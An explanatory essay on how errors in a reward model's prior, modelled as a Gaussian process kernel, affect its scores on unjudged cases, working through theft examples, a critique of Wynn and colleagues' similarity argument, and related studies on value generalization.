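# Which errors in a reward model's prior do most harm in new situations

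## How a prior turns judged cases into predictions about new ones

A reward model is a function, learned from human judgments, that scores an action or an answer. Companies that build language models use one to extend the judgments of a limited pool of raters to all the text a system might produce. The raters judge some answers, the reward model learns from those judgments, and the companies then train the language model to produce answers that score well. Developers usually build the reward model from an existing language model, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows in code. They add a small linear layer that takes the model's final hidden state (the list of numbers that encodes the prompt and answer) and outputs a single number as the score.

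Raters mostly compare answers instead of grading them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory of deep learning, gives the reason: a rater may have no idea whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1, and still know which of two answers is better. The standard model of such choices, named after Bradley and Terry, ties them to the scores $r_i$ and $r_j$ of the two answers:

$$P(\text{rater prefers } i \text{ to } j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}$$

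A gap of 1 between the scores means the rater picks the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time; a gap of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices raters made as probable as possible.

Those choices don't determine the overall level of the scores. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing, even if the constant varies from prompt to prompt. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, met this problem when combining the scores of several reward models. They added a penalty that pulls the two scores of each compared pair towards a sum of zero. This works, but it relies on an assumption about the level of the reward that did not come from the raters.

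The judgments leave a bigger gap for answers that nobody compared, because infinitely many functions agree on the judged cases but differ elsewhere. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many predictors with similar error on the training distribution. Testing on held-out cases from that distribution cannot distinguish these predictors, even if they behave very differently on other cases.

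To measure how much reward models can diverge, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The 25 had similar accuracy on held-out comparisons. For summaries of Reddit posts, models of the largest size averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when each model was used to select the highest-scoring of 16 newly sampled outputs, two models from different pretraining runs selected different outputs more than half the time. Some of this disagreement could come from near-ties among decent summaries. The pretraining seed also mattered, because reward models scored a selected output higher when they came from the same pretraining run as the model that selected it, and near-ties would not produce that pattern.

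Those scores therefore came from something other than the judgments. Bayesian statisticians call it the prior, meaning everything the learner assumes about the reward before it sees a judgment.

### The Gaussian process prior

Much of the theory starts with Gaussian processes because their prior can be written in one line, whereas nobody can read the prior of a large neural network off its weights. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of cases follow a joint normal distribution. A mean and a kernel specify it. The mean $m(x)$ is the reward the learner expects for case $x$ before seeing any data, and the kernel $k(x,x')$ is the covariance it assumes between the rewards of two cases. In *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025) interpret the kernel as a measure of how similar two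 cases are. If two cases have a high kernel value, learning that one is bad lowers the reward the learner predicts for the other.

A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel, $k(x,x')=\exp(-\lVert x-x'\rVert^2/\gamma^2)$. It equals 1 for identical cases, 0.37 at a distance of $\gamma$, 0.02 at twice that distance and 0.0001 at three times. The parameter $\gamma$ is one version of the length scale, the distance over which one case affects predictions about another.

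A table of similarities is a kernel only if no weighted sum of rewards could have a negative variance. For example, if stealing a car has similarity 0.9 to each of two other actions, and all variances are 1, then those two actions must have a similarity of at least 0.62 to each other. The designer is free to choose any kernel that meets this constraint, and Duvenaud, in *The Kernel Cookbook*, attributes almost all of a Gaussian process's behaviour on new cases to that choice.

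How do judgments enter? One can picture drawing an enormous number of functions from the prior, throwing away those that miss the data, and averaging the rest. Dive into Deep Learning's *Introduction to Gaussian Processes* illustrates this with plotted curves, all of which run through the same observations and spread out between them. Nobody has to do the drawing, since the average has an exact formula, the posterior mean:

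$$\bar m(x)=m(x)+k(x,X)\,(K+s^2I)^{-1}\,(y-m(X))$$

The terms are these:

- $x$ is the new case, $X$ the list of judged cases and $y$ the list of their judgments, here as numerical scores.
- $m(x)$ and $m(X)$ are the prior mean at the new case and at the judged cases. Another name for the prior mean is the default value.
- $K$ holds the training similarities, the kernel's values between every pair of judged cases.
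- $k(x,X)$ is a row of cross similarities, the kernel's values between the new case and each judged one. With several new cases, the rows stack into a matrix, $K^*$.
- $s^2$ is the variance of the noise that the learner assumes in the judgments, and $I$ is the identity matrix.

The formula is easiest to follow from right to left. The last bracket holds the surprises, the amounts by which the judgments differ from the default. The inverse matrix turns these into weights, correcting for judged cases that largely repeat one another and discounting for noise. Multiplying the weights by the cross similarities gives the adjustment for the new case, which is added to the default value. *Convergence Guarantees for Gaussian Process Means With Misspecified Likelihoods and Smoothness* (Wynne, Briol and Girolami, 2020) points out that the exact formula needs numerical judgments with either no noise or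 Gaussian noise of known variance. A learner that works from comparisons has to approximate, but it uses the kernel in the same way.

A learner without probabilistic beliefs can make the same predictions. Kernel ridge regression looks for a function that keeps the squared error on the data small, plus a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on the function's complexity as measured by the kernel. Kanagawa and colleagues show that when the prior mean is zero and $\lambda$ is $s^2/n$, where $n$ is the number of judged cases, this method makes exactly the same prediction as the Bayesian one. The penalty plays the role of the prior, so errors in the prior have the same effect when they are built into the penalty.

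Neural reward models can be analyzed in a similar way. If training changed only the final linear layer, and that layer's weights had independent normal priors of equal variance, the reward model would be a Gaussian process whose kernel is proportional to the dot product of two answers' hidden states. In practice developers usually train the whole network, so the hidden states change too and the correspondence is only approximate. Even so, the way a network computes its score can act as a prior. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that two types of reward model generalized differently, even though they can share their data, loss function and starting language model and differ only in how they compute the score.

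### Stealing candy, returning a wallet, stealing a car

*Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) gives the example of a household robot that is penalized for stealing candy. Its owner wants it to infer that other thefts are bad too, without having to try them. Three actions and some invented numbers are enough to work through the formula by hand.

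A judge gives stealing candy $-1$ and returning a lost wallet $+1$. Stealing a car is new. The prior mean is zero and every action has variance 1. Write $a=0.8$ for the similarity of car theft to candy theft, $b=0.1$ for its similarity to returning the wallet, and $c=0.2$ for the similarity of the two judged actions to each other. Then

$$K+s^2I=\begin{pmatrix}1+s^2 & c\\ c & 1+s^2\end{pmatrix},\qquad y=\begin{pmatrix}-1\\ +1\end{pmatrix}.$$

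Multiplying this matrix by $y$ gives back $y$ times $(1-c+s^2)$, so the inverse simply divides $y$ by that number. The prediction for stealing a car is

$$\bar m(\text{car})=\frac{b-a}{1-c+s^2}.$$

Without noise, the two judgments get weights of $-1.25$ and $+1.25$. Their magnitudes exceed 1 because the judged actions have a similarity of 0.2, so each judgment shifts the other action's score toward its own value, and the weights must offset this for both scores to match their judgments (for candy, $-1.25+0.2\times1.25=-1$). Stealing a car then scores $0.8\times(-1.25)+0.1\times1.25=-0.875$. With a noise variance of 0.2, the weights shrink to $-1$ and $+1$, and the score for stealing a car becomes $-0.7$.

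The robot correctly infers from the candy case that stealing a car is bad. But the model scores it as slightly less bad than stealing candy, while most people would call it worse. The two judgments and three similarities contain no information about how the harm grows with the value of the thing stolen.

The Gaussian process also returns a variance for its prediction, $k(x,x)-k(x,X)(K+s^2I)^{-1}k(X,x)$, where $k(X,x)$ is the row of cross similarities written as a column. Without noise, the variance here is about 0.36, so the standard deviation is 0.6. If we take the prediction and its variance at face value, there is roughly a 7% chance that stealing a car has a positive reward.

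Wynn and colleagues derive the general formula for two judged cases, then simplify it by assuming the new case is equally similar to both. When the two judgments are opposite, they cancel and the simplified formula always gives zero, so the example needs $a$ and $b$ to differ. Errors in $a$, $b$ and $c$ do different amounts of harm.

### Patterns and their weights

The kernel can also be described by how it smooths functions over the cases, rather than pair by pair. Smoothing replaces a function's value at each case with an average over all cases, weighted by their similarity to that case. This changes the shape of most functions, but a few only shrink or grow. These are the kernel's eigenfunctions, the independent patterns into which it splits all functions. The factor by which smoothing rescales an eigenfunction is its eigenvalue, which is the weight the prior gives that pattern.

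Suppose the candy theft and the returned wallet are the only cases, and each occurs half the time. Every reward function is then a mixture of two patterns. One gives both actions the same score, and smoothing multiplies it by $(1+0.2)/2=0.6$. The other gives them opposite scores, and smoothing multiplies it by $(1-0.2)/2=0.4$. The prior therefore mildly favors equal scores, but the actual judgments, $-1$ and $+1$, consist entirely of the opposite-score pattern.

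Kanagawa and colleagues consider a larger example in which the cases lie along a loop, like hours on a clock. For the kernels they use, the patterns are a constant and waves that go round the loop once, twice, three times and so on. A wave with $m$ cycles has weight $m^{-2s}$, where $s$ (unrelated to the noise) sets how smooth the kernel is. The ten-cycle wave has a hundredth of the weight of the one-cycle wave at $s=1$, and a ten-thousandth at $s=2$. Patterns with more weight take fewer judged cases to learn, so a learner with this prior picks up broad trends before fine exceptions.

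The patterns depend on which cases occur as well as on the kernel. If candy thefts make up nine tenths of the cases in the two-action world, the similarities stay the same, but the weights become about 0.90 and 0.10. The pattern with the larger weight is now mostly the score of stealing candy, and the other is almost entirely the score of returning the wallet. Few of the learner's cases involve the wallet, so it learns that score slowly.

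### When the cases change

Covariate shift occurs when the distribution of cases changes but the true reward of each case stays the same. For example, a robot may get the chance to steal a car for the first time, but stealing one was just as wrong before. The training procedure for language models itself causes covariate shift, because raters judge one model's answers, and training against the reward model then produces a different model that gives different answers.

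A survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), cites an experiment in which a reward model ranked 72.3% of pairs correctly when both prompts and answers resembled its training data. Replacing some words in the answers with random ones lowered its accuracy to 65.69%. Translating the prompts into other languages lowered it only to 70.29%, for a model pretrained on many languages. Translation is the cleaner test of covariate shift, because random words can make the better answer in a pair worse, which also changes its true reward.

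How much a shift hurts depends on where the new cases fall. If judged cases surround a new one, the task is interpolation, and the posterior standard deviation shrinks towards zero as more judged cases are added nearby. Beyond the judged cases, the task is extrapolation. Under the squared-exponential kernel, the cross similarities there fall to nearly zero, so the second half of the formula vanishes and the prediction returns to the default value. Suppose the robot considers poisoning a well, and the kernel gives that action no similarity to candy theft or to returning wallets. Poisoning the well then scores exactly 0, which is higher than the score for stealing candy. A dot-product kernel errs differently, by extending any trend in the judged cases in a straight line without limit.

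The eigenfunctions are of little help in regions that the training cases don't cover. Kanagawa and colleagues note that the distribution of cases doesn't determine the eigenfunctions' values in a region where it has no probability. A list of weights computed from training cases can be used to predict how well a learner will do on more cases of that kind, but not how well it will do in such a region.

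### The parts that can be wrong

A misspecified prior is one that differs from the process that generates the true reward, or that cannot represent that reward. Wang and Jing (2022), in *Gaussian process regression*, describe the cleanest form of the first kind, in which the truth is a random draw from a Gaussian process with one correlation function and the learner computes its predictions with a different, "imposed" one. People's values are presumably not a random draw from anything, so treating the true reward as one is a convenience, but it shows that the error can be in any of several places.

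- The similarities may be off, either among the judged cases ($c$ in the example) or between judged and new ones ($a$ and $b$).
- The set of patterns that the prior can express may be too small. A linear layer can score only what the hidden states encode. If bought candy and stolen candy produced the same hidden state, no amount of feedback would separate them.
- The weights on the patterns may be in the wrong order, with a feature such as length far ahead of accuracy.
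- Smoothness, the number of derivatives the prior expects the reward function to have, may not suit a reward with sharp boundaries. The length scale may spread a verdict over actions it has no bearing on, or confine it to near-duplicates.
- The default value may be too kind or too harsh for cases unlike anything judged.
- The variance and the noise may be wrong. Without noise, the overall variance has no effect on the car's score and only widens or narrows the uncertainty around it. With noise, the ratio of the two decides how far the model moves for each judgment. Wynne and colleagues add that real noise often varies from case to case or has heavy tails, while the convenient formula assumes neither.

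These entries overlap. On the loop, for instance, smoothness is just how fast the weights fall. The distinction between wrong weights and missing patterns is similar to one that *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) draws for hand-written rewards, between proxies that measure the right things in the wrong proportions and proxies that measure different things altogether.

More judgments can make up for a small prior weight, but not for a weight of zero. If the similarity between the two judged actions rises to $c=0.99$, the prior gives almost no weight to the pattern of opposite scores. With a noise variance of 0.2, one judgment of each action then recovers only about 5% of the difference between their scores. Twenty judgments of each recover half, and 380 recover 95%. At $c=1$ the weight is zero, and even a million judgments recover nothing, because the model still averages $-1$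 and $+1$ and scores both actions 0.

The general result is similar. Van der Vaart and van Zanten (2008) observe in *Rates of contraction of posterior distributions based on Gaussian process priors* that the posterior puts all its probability on the support of the prior. It therefore cannot converge to a truth outside that support. For a zero-mean Gaussian process, the support is the set of functions that weighted sums of the kernel's values can approximate arbitrarily closely. *Posterior consistency of Gaussian process prior for nonparametric binary regression* notes that for many kernels this set includes every continuous function. The set is much more limited for kernels built from a fixed, finite list of features, such as a linear layer over frozen hidden states, once the cases outnumber the features.

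Even when the truth is in the prior's support, learning it can be slow. One prior that van der Vaart and van Zanten study builds a probability density from Brownian motion, a very jagged random path. If the truth is at least as smooth as such a path, the guaranteed error after $n$ observations falls as $n^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many observations. If the truth is half as smooth, the rate is $n^{-1/8}$, and halving the error takes 256 times as many. These guarantees also apply only in the region the data come from. If every judgment concerns candy, a reward model whose kernel could represent the wrongness of poisoning wells will still give poisoning wells the default score.

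Three questions then apply to an error in any part on the list: whether more data can correct it, whether the new situations make it matter, and whether optimizing the learned reward selects for it. More judgments of the same kind gradually correct a wrong weight but don't supply a missing pattern. A poor default value can be harmless as long as every case resembles a judged one, but determine the score when a case does not. A system that searches for the highest score disproportionately selects answers that the model overestimates, so an error that is rare among ordinary answers can be common among the selected ones.

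## Similarity between judged cases and new cases

Wynn and colleagues argue that an error in a cross similarity harms predictions about new cases more than an equally large error in a training similarity. In the three-action example, errors in $a$ and $b$, the similarities of car theft to the two judged actions, would therefore do more harm than equally large errors in $c$, the similarity of those two actions to each other.

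Geostatisticians use nearly the same formula, called kriging, to estimate things like the ore in the ground between drill holes. In *Kriging Interpolation*, Goovaerts (2019) explains that the cross similarities capture how near each measurement is to the target, while the training similarities capture redundancy, since two measurements taken side by side hold little more information than one. In the worked example, two of the five measurements are equally far from the target, but one gets less weight because it has a close neighbour. Simpler methods such as inverse distance weighting use only the distances to the target. They work badly when the measurements cluster, but they still produce an estimate, whereas without cross similarities there would be no basis for one.

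### The argument from two judged cases

Wynn and colleagues compare a teacher, whose kernel is right, with a student whose kernel differs. Both learn from the same judgments, $y_0$ and $y_1$, and the error is the gap between their predictions. Each case has variance $\sigma^2$, the two judged cases have similarity $c_p$, and the new case has the same similarity $c_g$ to both. The posterior mean then reduces to

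$$\hat y=\frac{c_g\,(y_0+y_1)}{\sigma^2+c_p}.$$

If the student has $c_g$ wrong by $\epsilon$, the prediction error is $\epsilon\,|y_0+y_1|/(\sigma^2+c_p)$. If the student instead has $c_p$ wrong by $\epsilon$, using $c_p'$, that prediction error is multiplied by $c_g/(\sigma^2+c_p')$.

The paper concludes from this that the cross error is larger. That requires $c_g < \sigma^2+c_p'$, a condition the paper doesn't mention but which holds in every ordinary case. With variances of 1 and no negative similarities, $c_g$ is at most $\sqrt{(1+c_p')/2}$ for any valid kernel, so the training error does at most 71% as much damage as the cross error.

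An error in $c_g$ moves the score more than an equal error in $c_p$ partly because it changes more than one similarity. Suppose stealing candy and stealing a bicycle both get $-1$, with $c_p=0.2$ and $c_g=0.6$, so that stealing a car scores $-1$. Lowering $c_g$ by 0.1 moves the score by 0.167, and raising $c_p$ by 0.1 moves it by 0.077. But lowering $c_g$ changes the car theft's similarity to both judged thefts. Lowering only one of those similarities by 0.1 moves the score by 0.083, only slightly more than the change in $c_p$ does.

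### Equal errors in the three-action example

The derivation leaves out the situation where the judgments conflict and the model has to decide which one applies, but the candy and wallet example covers it. The score for stealing a car in that example was $(b-a)/(1-c+s^2)$, which becomes $(b-a)/(1-c)$ without noise.

| Kernel | Score for stealing a car |
|---|---|
| original: $a=0.8$, $b=0.1$, $c=0.2$ | $-0.875$ |
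| $a$ lowered to 0.5 | $-0.5$ |
| $c$ raised to 0.5 | $-1.4$ |
| $a$ and $b$ swapped | $+0.875$ |

The second and third rows both contain an error of 0.3, but the error in the training similarity moves the score by 0.525, compared with 0.375 for the other error. If harm means distance from the right score, this example already contradicts the claim. For small errors, the effect of an error in $c$ is exactly the effect of the same error in $a$ multiplied by the size of the predicted score. Training similarities therefore matter more once the model predicts a score more extreme than the judgments.

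The direction of the error matters more to the car's owner. Overstating $c$ makes the robot overestimate how bad car theft is, but it still leaves the car alone. Swapping $a$ and $b$ makes the robot steal the car. No error in $c$ can do that, because $1-c+s^2$ is never negative.

An error in $c$ also doesn't change the ranking of new actions, because it rescales all their scores by the same factor. A robot that picks the highest-scoring new action therefore makes the same choice. Errors in cross similarities differ between new actions, so a search for the highest score can select actions whose errors raise their scores. If 100 new actions all deserve the same score, and every cross similarity has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the top-scoring action will be overrated by about 0.44 on average.

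This protection depends on the judgments being exactly opposite. When they aren't, the similarity between training cases can also flip the sign of a new action's score. If the judgments are $-1$ and $+0.5$, and the new action has similarity 0.5 to the bad action and 0.8 to the good one, it scores $-0.1$ when $c=0$. Raising $c$ to 0.5 changes the score to $+0.23$, because the new action's similarity to the good action now accounts for most of its similarity to the bad one.

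### Near-duplicates with opposite judgments

Training similarities do the most damage when a kernel treats two judged cases as almost the same but people judge them very differently. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, made similar pairs by slightly rewording 30 moral scenarios from earlier studies in ways that changed the meaning a lot. People rated cutting off a local elder's beard "to shame him" at $-2.94$ and "to shave him" at $+0.48$, while GPT-4o-mini rated them $-3.90$ and $-3.82$. People rated closing an elevator door on an elderly neighbour at $-2.36$ and on an elderly mosquito at $+1.22$, while the model rated them $-3.47$ and $-3.28$. GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model, and a chatbot's ratings are not a kernel, but a model that represents the two sentences almost identically would be expected to give them near-equal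 ratings.

Suppose a reward model gives the two beard sentences a similarity of $c=0.9$, and raters score the shaming $-1$ and the shaving $+1$. A new action, cutting off a prisoner's hair to humiliate him, has similarity $a=0.8$ to the shaming and $b=0.5$ to the shaving. Without noise, the model scores it $(b-a)/(1-c)=-0.3/0.1=-3.0$, three times as negative as the shaming. If $c$ were $0.5$ and the other similarities stayed the same, the score would be $-0.6$.

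The model needs weights of $-10$ and $+10$ on the cross similarities to give opposite scores to two cases that it treats as nearly identical. The two kinds of error compound because these weights also multiply any error in $a$ or $b$. An error of 0.1 in either $a$ or $b$ now changes the score by a full point.

The same prediction is also a weighted sum of the judgments, with weights of 1.84 on the shaming and $-1.16$ on the shaving. Goovaerts describes how such negative weights arise in kriging when a measurement close to the target screens another behind it. They allow estimates outside the range of the data, which makes sense for ore because the drill is unlikely to have hit the richest spot. In a reward model they are more worrying. An action with $a$ and $b$ the other way round would score $+3$, three times the best judgment, and anything that optimizes the reward will search for such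 actions.

Statisticians call the underlying problem ill-conditioning. The condition number of a matrix is its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest, and it limits how much inverting the matrix can magnify small relative errors. For two judged cases with similarity $c$, it is $(1+c)/(1-c)$, which is 1.5 at $c=0.2$ and 19 at $c=0.9$. *Efficient Gaussian Process Regression for Large Data Sets* (2011) gives an example with a condition number of about 400, in which changing the kernel from $e^{-(x-y)^2}$ to $e^{-0.75(x-y)^2}$ barely alters the matrix of similarities but drastically alters its inverse. Ill-conditioning comes from points being crowded together, and a large dataset doesn't necessarily have it. For a simple exponential kernel on a line, *Numerically Stable Sparse Gaussian Processes via Minimum Separation using Cover Trees* (2022) shows that the condition number stays bounded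 for any number of points a fixed distance apart, and goes to infinity as that distance shrinks to zero.

Assuming some noise in the judgments helps. A noise variance of 0.5 moves the score for humiliating the prisoner from $-3.0$ to $-0.5$. But the two beard cases then score $-0.17$ and $+0.17$, which mostly erases the distinction that the raters drew. Collecting more judgments of the same two actions also undoes much of the benefit, since averaging ten judgments of each cuts the effective noise variance to 0.05 and lowers the prisoner score to $-2.0$. A judgment on the prisoner case itself, or on something close to it, would help.

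### Many judged cases

Wynn and colleagues extend their argument to $n$ judged cases that are interchangeable, meaning that every pair of them has similarity $c_p$, and the new case has similarity $c_g$ to each. All variances are 1 and there is no noise. Every row of the matrix $K$ then adds up to $1+(n-1)c_p$, so multiplying the inverse matrix by a column of ones simply divides the ones by that number. The prediction follows at once:

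$$\hat y=\frac{c_g\sum_i y_i}{1+(n-1)c_p}.$$

The paper gives the correct inverse matrix and then a prediction that doesn't follow from it. In the version that Wynn and colleagues published at the NeurIPS conference, the factor in front of the summed judgments is

$$\frac{n\,c_g\,[1+(k-2)c_p]}{(1-c_p)[1+(k-1)c_p]},$$

where $k$ apparently stands for $n$. For two cases this comes to $2c_g/(1-c_p^2)$, while the paper's own two-case formula has $c_g/(1+c_p)$. At $c_p=0.2$ the printed factor is 2.5 times too large.

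The paper then argues that the harm from cross errors grows in proportion to the error, while the harm from training errors grows more slowly. These growth rates alone wouldn't show which harm is larger when the errors are small. Under the corrected formula, the claim about training errors isn't always true, because understating $c_p$ does harm that grows faster than the error.

The general claim fails when $n=11$, all judgments equal 1, $c_p=0.25$ and $c_g=0.5$. The prediction is then $5.5/3.5=1.57$. Lowering $c_p$ by 0.05 increases the prediction by 0.26, to 1.83, while raising $c_g$ by 0.05 increases it by 0.16, to 1.73. All three settings give valid kernels.

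Small errors of this kind in the training similarities change the prediction more than equal errors in the new case's similarity to the judged cases whenever $c_g$ exceeds $c_p+1/(n-1)$. This requires the new case to resemble the judged cases more than they resemble one another, as an ordinary theft might if the judges had seen eleven peculiar ones. But new situations that cause trouble are usually far from everything judged. If $c_g$ is only 0.1 in the example, the same error moves the prediction by 0.16 when it is in $c_g$ but by only 0.05 when it is in $c_p$. For a case with no similarity to anything judged, like the poisoned well, training similarities make no difference.

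More judgments of the same kind do not correct either error. As $n$ grows, the prediction approaches the average judgment times $c_g/c_p$, so if $c_g$ is 10% too high, every score is still 10% too high after a million judgments.

The counterexample also depends on all the errors pointing the same way. The change in $c_p$ alters 55 similarities, and the change in $c_g$ alters 11. The effect of a single entry comes from Xu, Miroszewski and colleagues (2026), in *Active Quantum Kernel Acquisition for Gaussian Process Regression*. They work with quantum computers that estimate each kernel value from repeated measurements, so every value has its own random error. Let $\alpha_i$ be the weight that the prediction puts on the cross similarity to judged case $i$, and $w_i$ the weight it puts on judgment $i$. A small error $\delta$ in that cross similarity moves the prediction by $\alpha_i\delta$.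 The same error in the training similarity between cases $i$ and $j$ moves it by

$$-(w_i\alpha_j+w_j\alpha_i)\,\delta.$$

With eleven cases, one cross similarity has 3.5 times the effect of one training similarity. If every entry had an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the errors would partly cancel, and the prediction would vary by about 0.047 from errors in the cross similarities and about 0.030 from errors in the training similarities. So Wynn and colleagues' claim holds here for independent errors but not for systematic ones, such as when a kernel understates every training similarity by the same amount.

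When the assumed noise is low, even scattered errors in $K$ can be serious. Xu and colleagues show that, in the worst case, inverting the matrix multiplies an error in $K$ by the inverse square of the noise variance, or about 100 at a variance of 0.1. In their tests, spreading half the measurements evenly and putting most of the rest on the most influential training pairs cut prediction error by 10–21% at moderate budgets, compared with measuring all pairs equally. Leaving even a few pairs unmeasured, with a placeholder similarity of 0.5, could ruin the predictions.

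### Fifty actions and ten values

Wynn and colleagues tested their claim on human judgments. They rewrote 50 situations from the Justice part of ETHICS, a dataset of moral scenarios, as actions an agent could take, such as refusing to pay a taxi driver or wearing a scary costume to a costume party. Twenty people rated every action from 0 to 100 on morality, and other groups of twenty rated the actions on nine other values, including honesty, loyalty and difficulty. Another 200 people rated how similar the actions were, which gave more than 20 ratings for each of the 1,225 pairs.

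The kernels came from 20 language models. Sixteen were embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers, and four were GPT models that rated the similarity of each pair of actions directly. Representational alignment, the rank correlation between a model's similarities and the human ones, ranged from 0.06 for Doc2Vec to 0.40 for GPT-4.

In each run the agent first made 1,000 choices among 25 of the actions. Every choice was from a random ten, and the agent received the average human rating of the action it took, plus a little noise. It then made 1,000 choices among the other 25 actions without learning any further. The researchers measured its average reward and counted how often it took a bad action, which they defined as one that people rated below 50. They ran this 100 times per kernel and computed alignment separately for the training similarities and the cross similarities.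 These are the correlations between alignment and reward:

| Value | Judged actions: training | Judged actions: cross | New actions: training | New actions: cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Integrity | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Loyalty | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Social status | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Compassion | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Popularity | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
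| Honesty | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Fairness | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Enjoyability | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Difficulty | 0.27 | 0.27 | −0.48 | −0.06 |

On new actions, cross similarities have the stronger correlation for nine of the ten values. The exception is difficulty, where better-aligned training similarities were associated with lower reward. Wynn and colleagues suspect that how hard an action seems depends too much on the person doing it.

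The two correlations rest on different numbers of pairs, which could account for some of the gap between them. With 25 judged and 25 new actions, there are 300 training pairs and 625 cross pairs. An alignment score computed from more pairs is less noisy, which by itself would raise its correlation with any other measure. The first two columns help check this, because the agent never uses the cross similarities when it chooses among judged actions. Any advantage the cross pairs have there must come from something else, such as better measurement. That advantage averages 0.03 over the nine values, compared with 0.25 on new actions. Alignment over all 1,225 pairs also predicts reward on new actions less well than alignment over the cross pairs alone (0.63 against 0.77 for morality). The number of pairs therefore explains little of the gap.

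The correlations still don't show whether equal errors do equal harm. A rank correlation isn't affected by an error that shifts all similarities by the same amount, so a kernel that understated every training similarity by 0.05, as in the counterexample, would get a perfect alignment score on those pairs. Reward in this experiment also depends only on which action the agent picks, so a training error that scales all scores up or down doesn't change the reward, however wrong the scores are. The experiment supports the narrower claim that cross similarities matter more for choosing well among new actions.

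Two further experiments changed the kernel directly. In the first, Wynn and colleagues built a kernel that treats two actions as similar if their descriptions have about the same number of characters. An agent trained on morality ratings with this length kernel took 438 bad actions in 1,000 choices among new actions, while an agent with a human kernel, based on the raters' own similarity judgments, took 18. The human kernel did much worse on some other values, with 410 bad actions for compassion and 398 for enjoyability, though the length kernel did even worse on both. So an agent can generalize some values poorly to new actions even when it uses the raters' own similarity judgments, which have perfect alignment by definition.

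The second experiment moved each language model's kernel step by step towards the human one. Performance improved for every model on every measure. Since only the similarities changed, this is better evidence than the correlations that similarities affect performance. But both experiments change training and cross similarities together, as does the simulated version of the study, in which agents with badly corrupted kernels did worse than a learner that treats every action separately. A direct test would replace only the cross similarities with human ones, then only the training similarities, and compare the results.

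The study is also small, with only fifty actions, all from one category of one dataset. The new actions are a random half of the same list, so the results are weak evidence about situations of a different kind. The ratings are averages over English-speaking internet users in the US, which hides any disagreement among them. The models are also old, and fifty everyday actions are too easy a test for chatbots of the GPT-4 and Llama 3 generation. When Wynn and colleagues let nine of these chatbots choose actions directly, even the worst averaged fewer than three immoral actions per run, and alignment correlated with reward at only 0.1.

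### Similarity and transfer in larger models

Later work supports the broader idea that a model extends what it learns to cases it treats as similar. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models*, trained the language model BERT to name the moral principle at stake in a situation. Kicking a kid out of his birthday party and not telling one's mother about smoking weed are both labelled as subverting authority, though the two sentences have almost nothing in common. The model fitted its training data well but did much worse on new situations. Increasing the training examples from 1,000 to as many as 210,000 brought no improvement on one dataset and a marginal one on the other, while accuracy on a sentiment task kept rising. The researchers conclude that the model needs a very similar situation in its training data to handle a new one. Disagreement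 among the people who labelled the situations could also limit accuracy, so the plateau alone doesn't prove this conclusion.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) measures how well a reward model's training comparisons connect to its test comparisons. Models trained on two safety datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, separated good answers from bad ones by reasonably large margins. But their training data connected poorly to the test questions, and they did worse on those questions than a model trained on a third dataset, SHP. Large margins therefore did not indicate that a model would do well on the new comparisons.

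Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) ran the closest recent test of cross similarities in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. They started with 66 values from the constitution that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, and fine-tuned four open models on 49 of them, one value at a time. Then they measured how far each fine-tuned model had shifted towards every other value, using 11,188 scenarios in which two values conflict. If similarity determines what carries over, training on one value should shift a model most towards the values most similar to that value.

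How well similarity correlated with the measured shifts depended on how Liu and colleagues measured similarity. When they compared written descriptions of the values, the rank correlation was just 0.05. When they compared the model's internal activity as it processed answers for and against each value, the best methods reached 0.45, and no symmetric measure could have done better than about 0.89. The text comparison used all-mpnet-base-v2, one of the embedding models that Wynn and colleagues had turned into kernels. A developer who checks cross similarities with an off-the-shelf embedding model may therefore be checking the wrong ones. However, Liu and colleagues studied language models fine-tuned on values, not reward models, and they compared each model's similarities with its own later behaviour. Their result shows where the effects of training spread, which may not be where people would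 want them to.

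## Distinctions the prior cannot represent

A reward model needs very large weights to distinguish two cases that its kernel treats as nearly identical. If the kernel treats them as exactly identical, no weights can distinguish them, and the model gives both the same score, which depends on how often each occurred in training.

Suppose a household robot's reward model records that the robot brought candy home, but not whether it paid. Buying candy deserves $+1$ and stealing it $-1$. With enough judgments, the score for bringing candy home converges to the average over the judged cases. If nine in ten of those were purchases, the average is $+0.8$, and its mean squared error of 0.36 is the lowest any single score can achieve on this mix. Then the robot runs out of money, and nine in ten of its chances to get candy are thefts. The best single score is now $-0.8$, but the model still gives $+0.8$,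 and its error rises to 2.92.

### A reward with two parts and a model with one

The same thing happens when the model has a useful feature but lacks another. Let the true reward of an answer be $x_1+x_2$, where $x_1$ is how clearly it is written and $x_2$ is how accurate it is. Both have mean zero and variance 1, and their correlation is $\rho$. A linear kernel that uses only $x_1$ can express only rewards of the form $bx_1$. The mean squared error of slope $b$ is

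$$E\big[(x_1+x_2-bx_1)^2\big]=(1-b)^2+2\rho(1-b)+1,$$

which is smallest at $b=1+\rho$, where it equals $1-\rho^2$.

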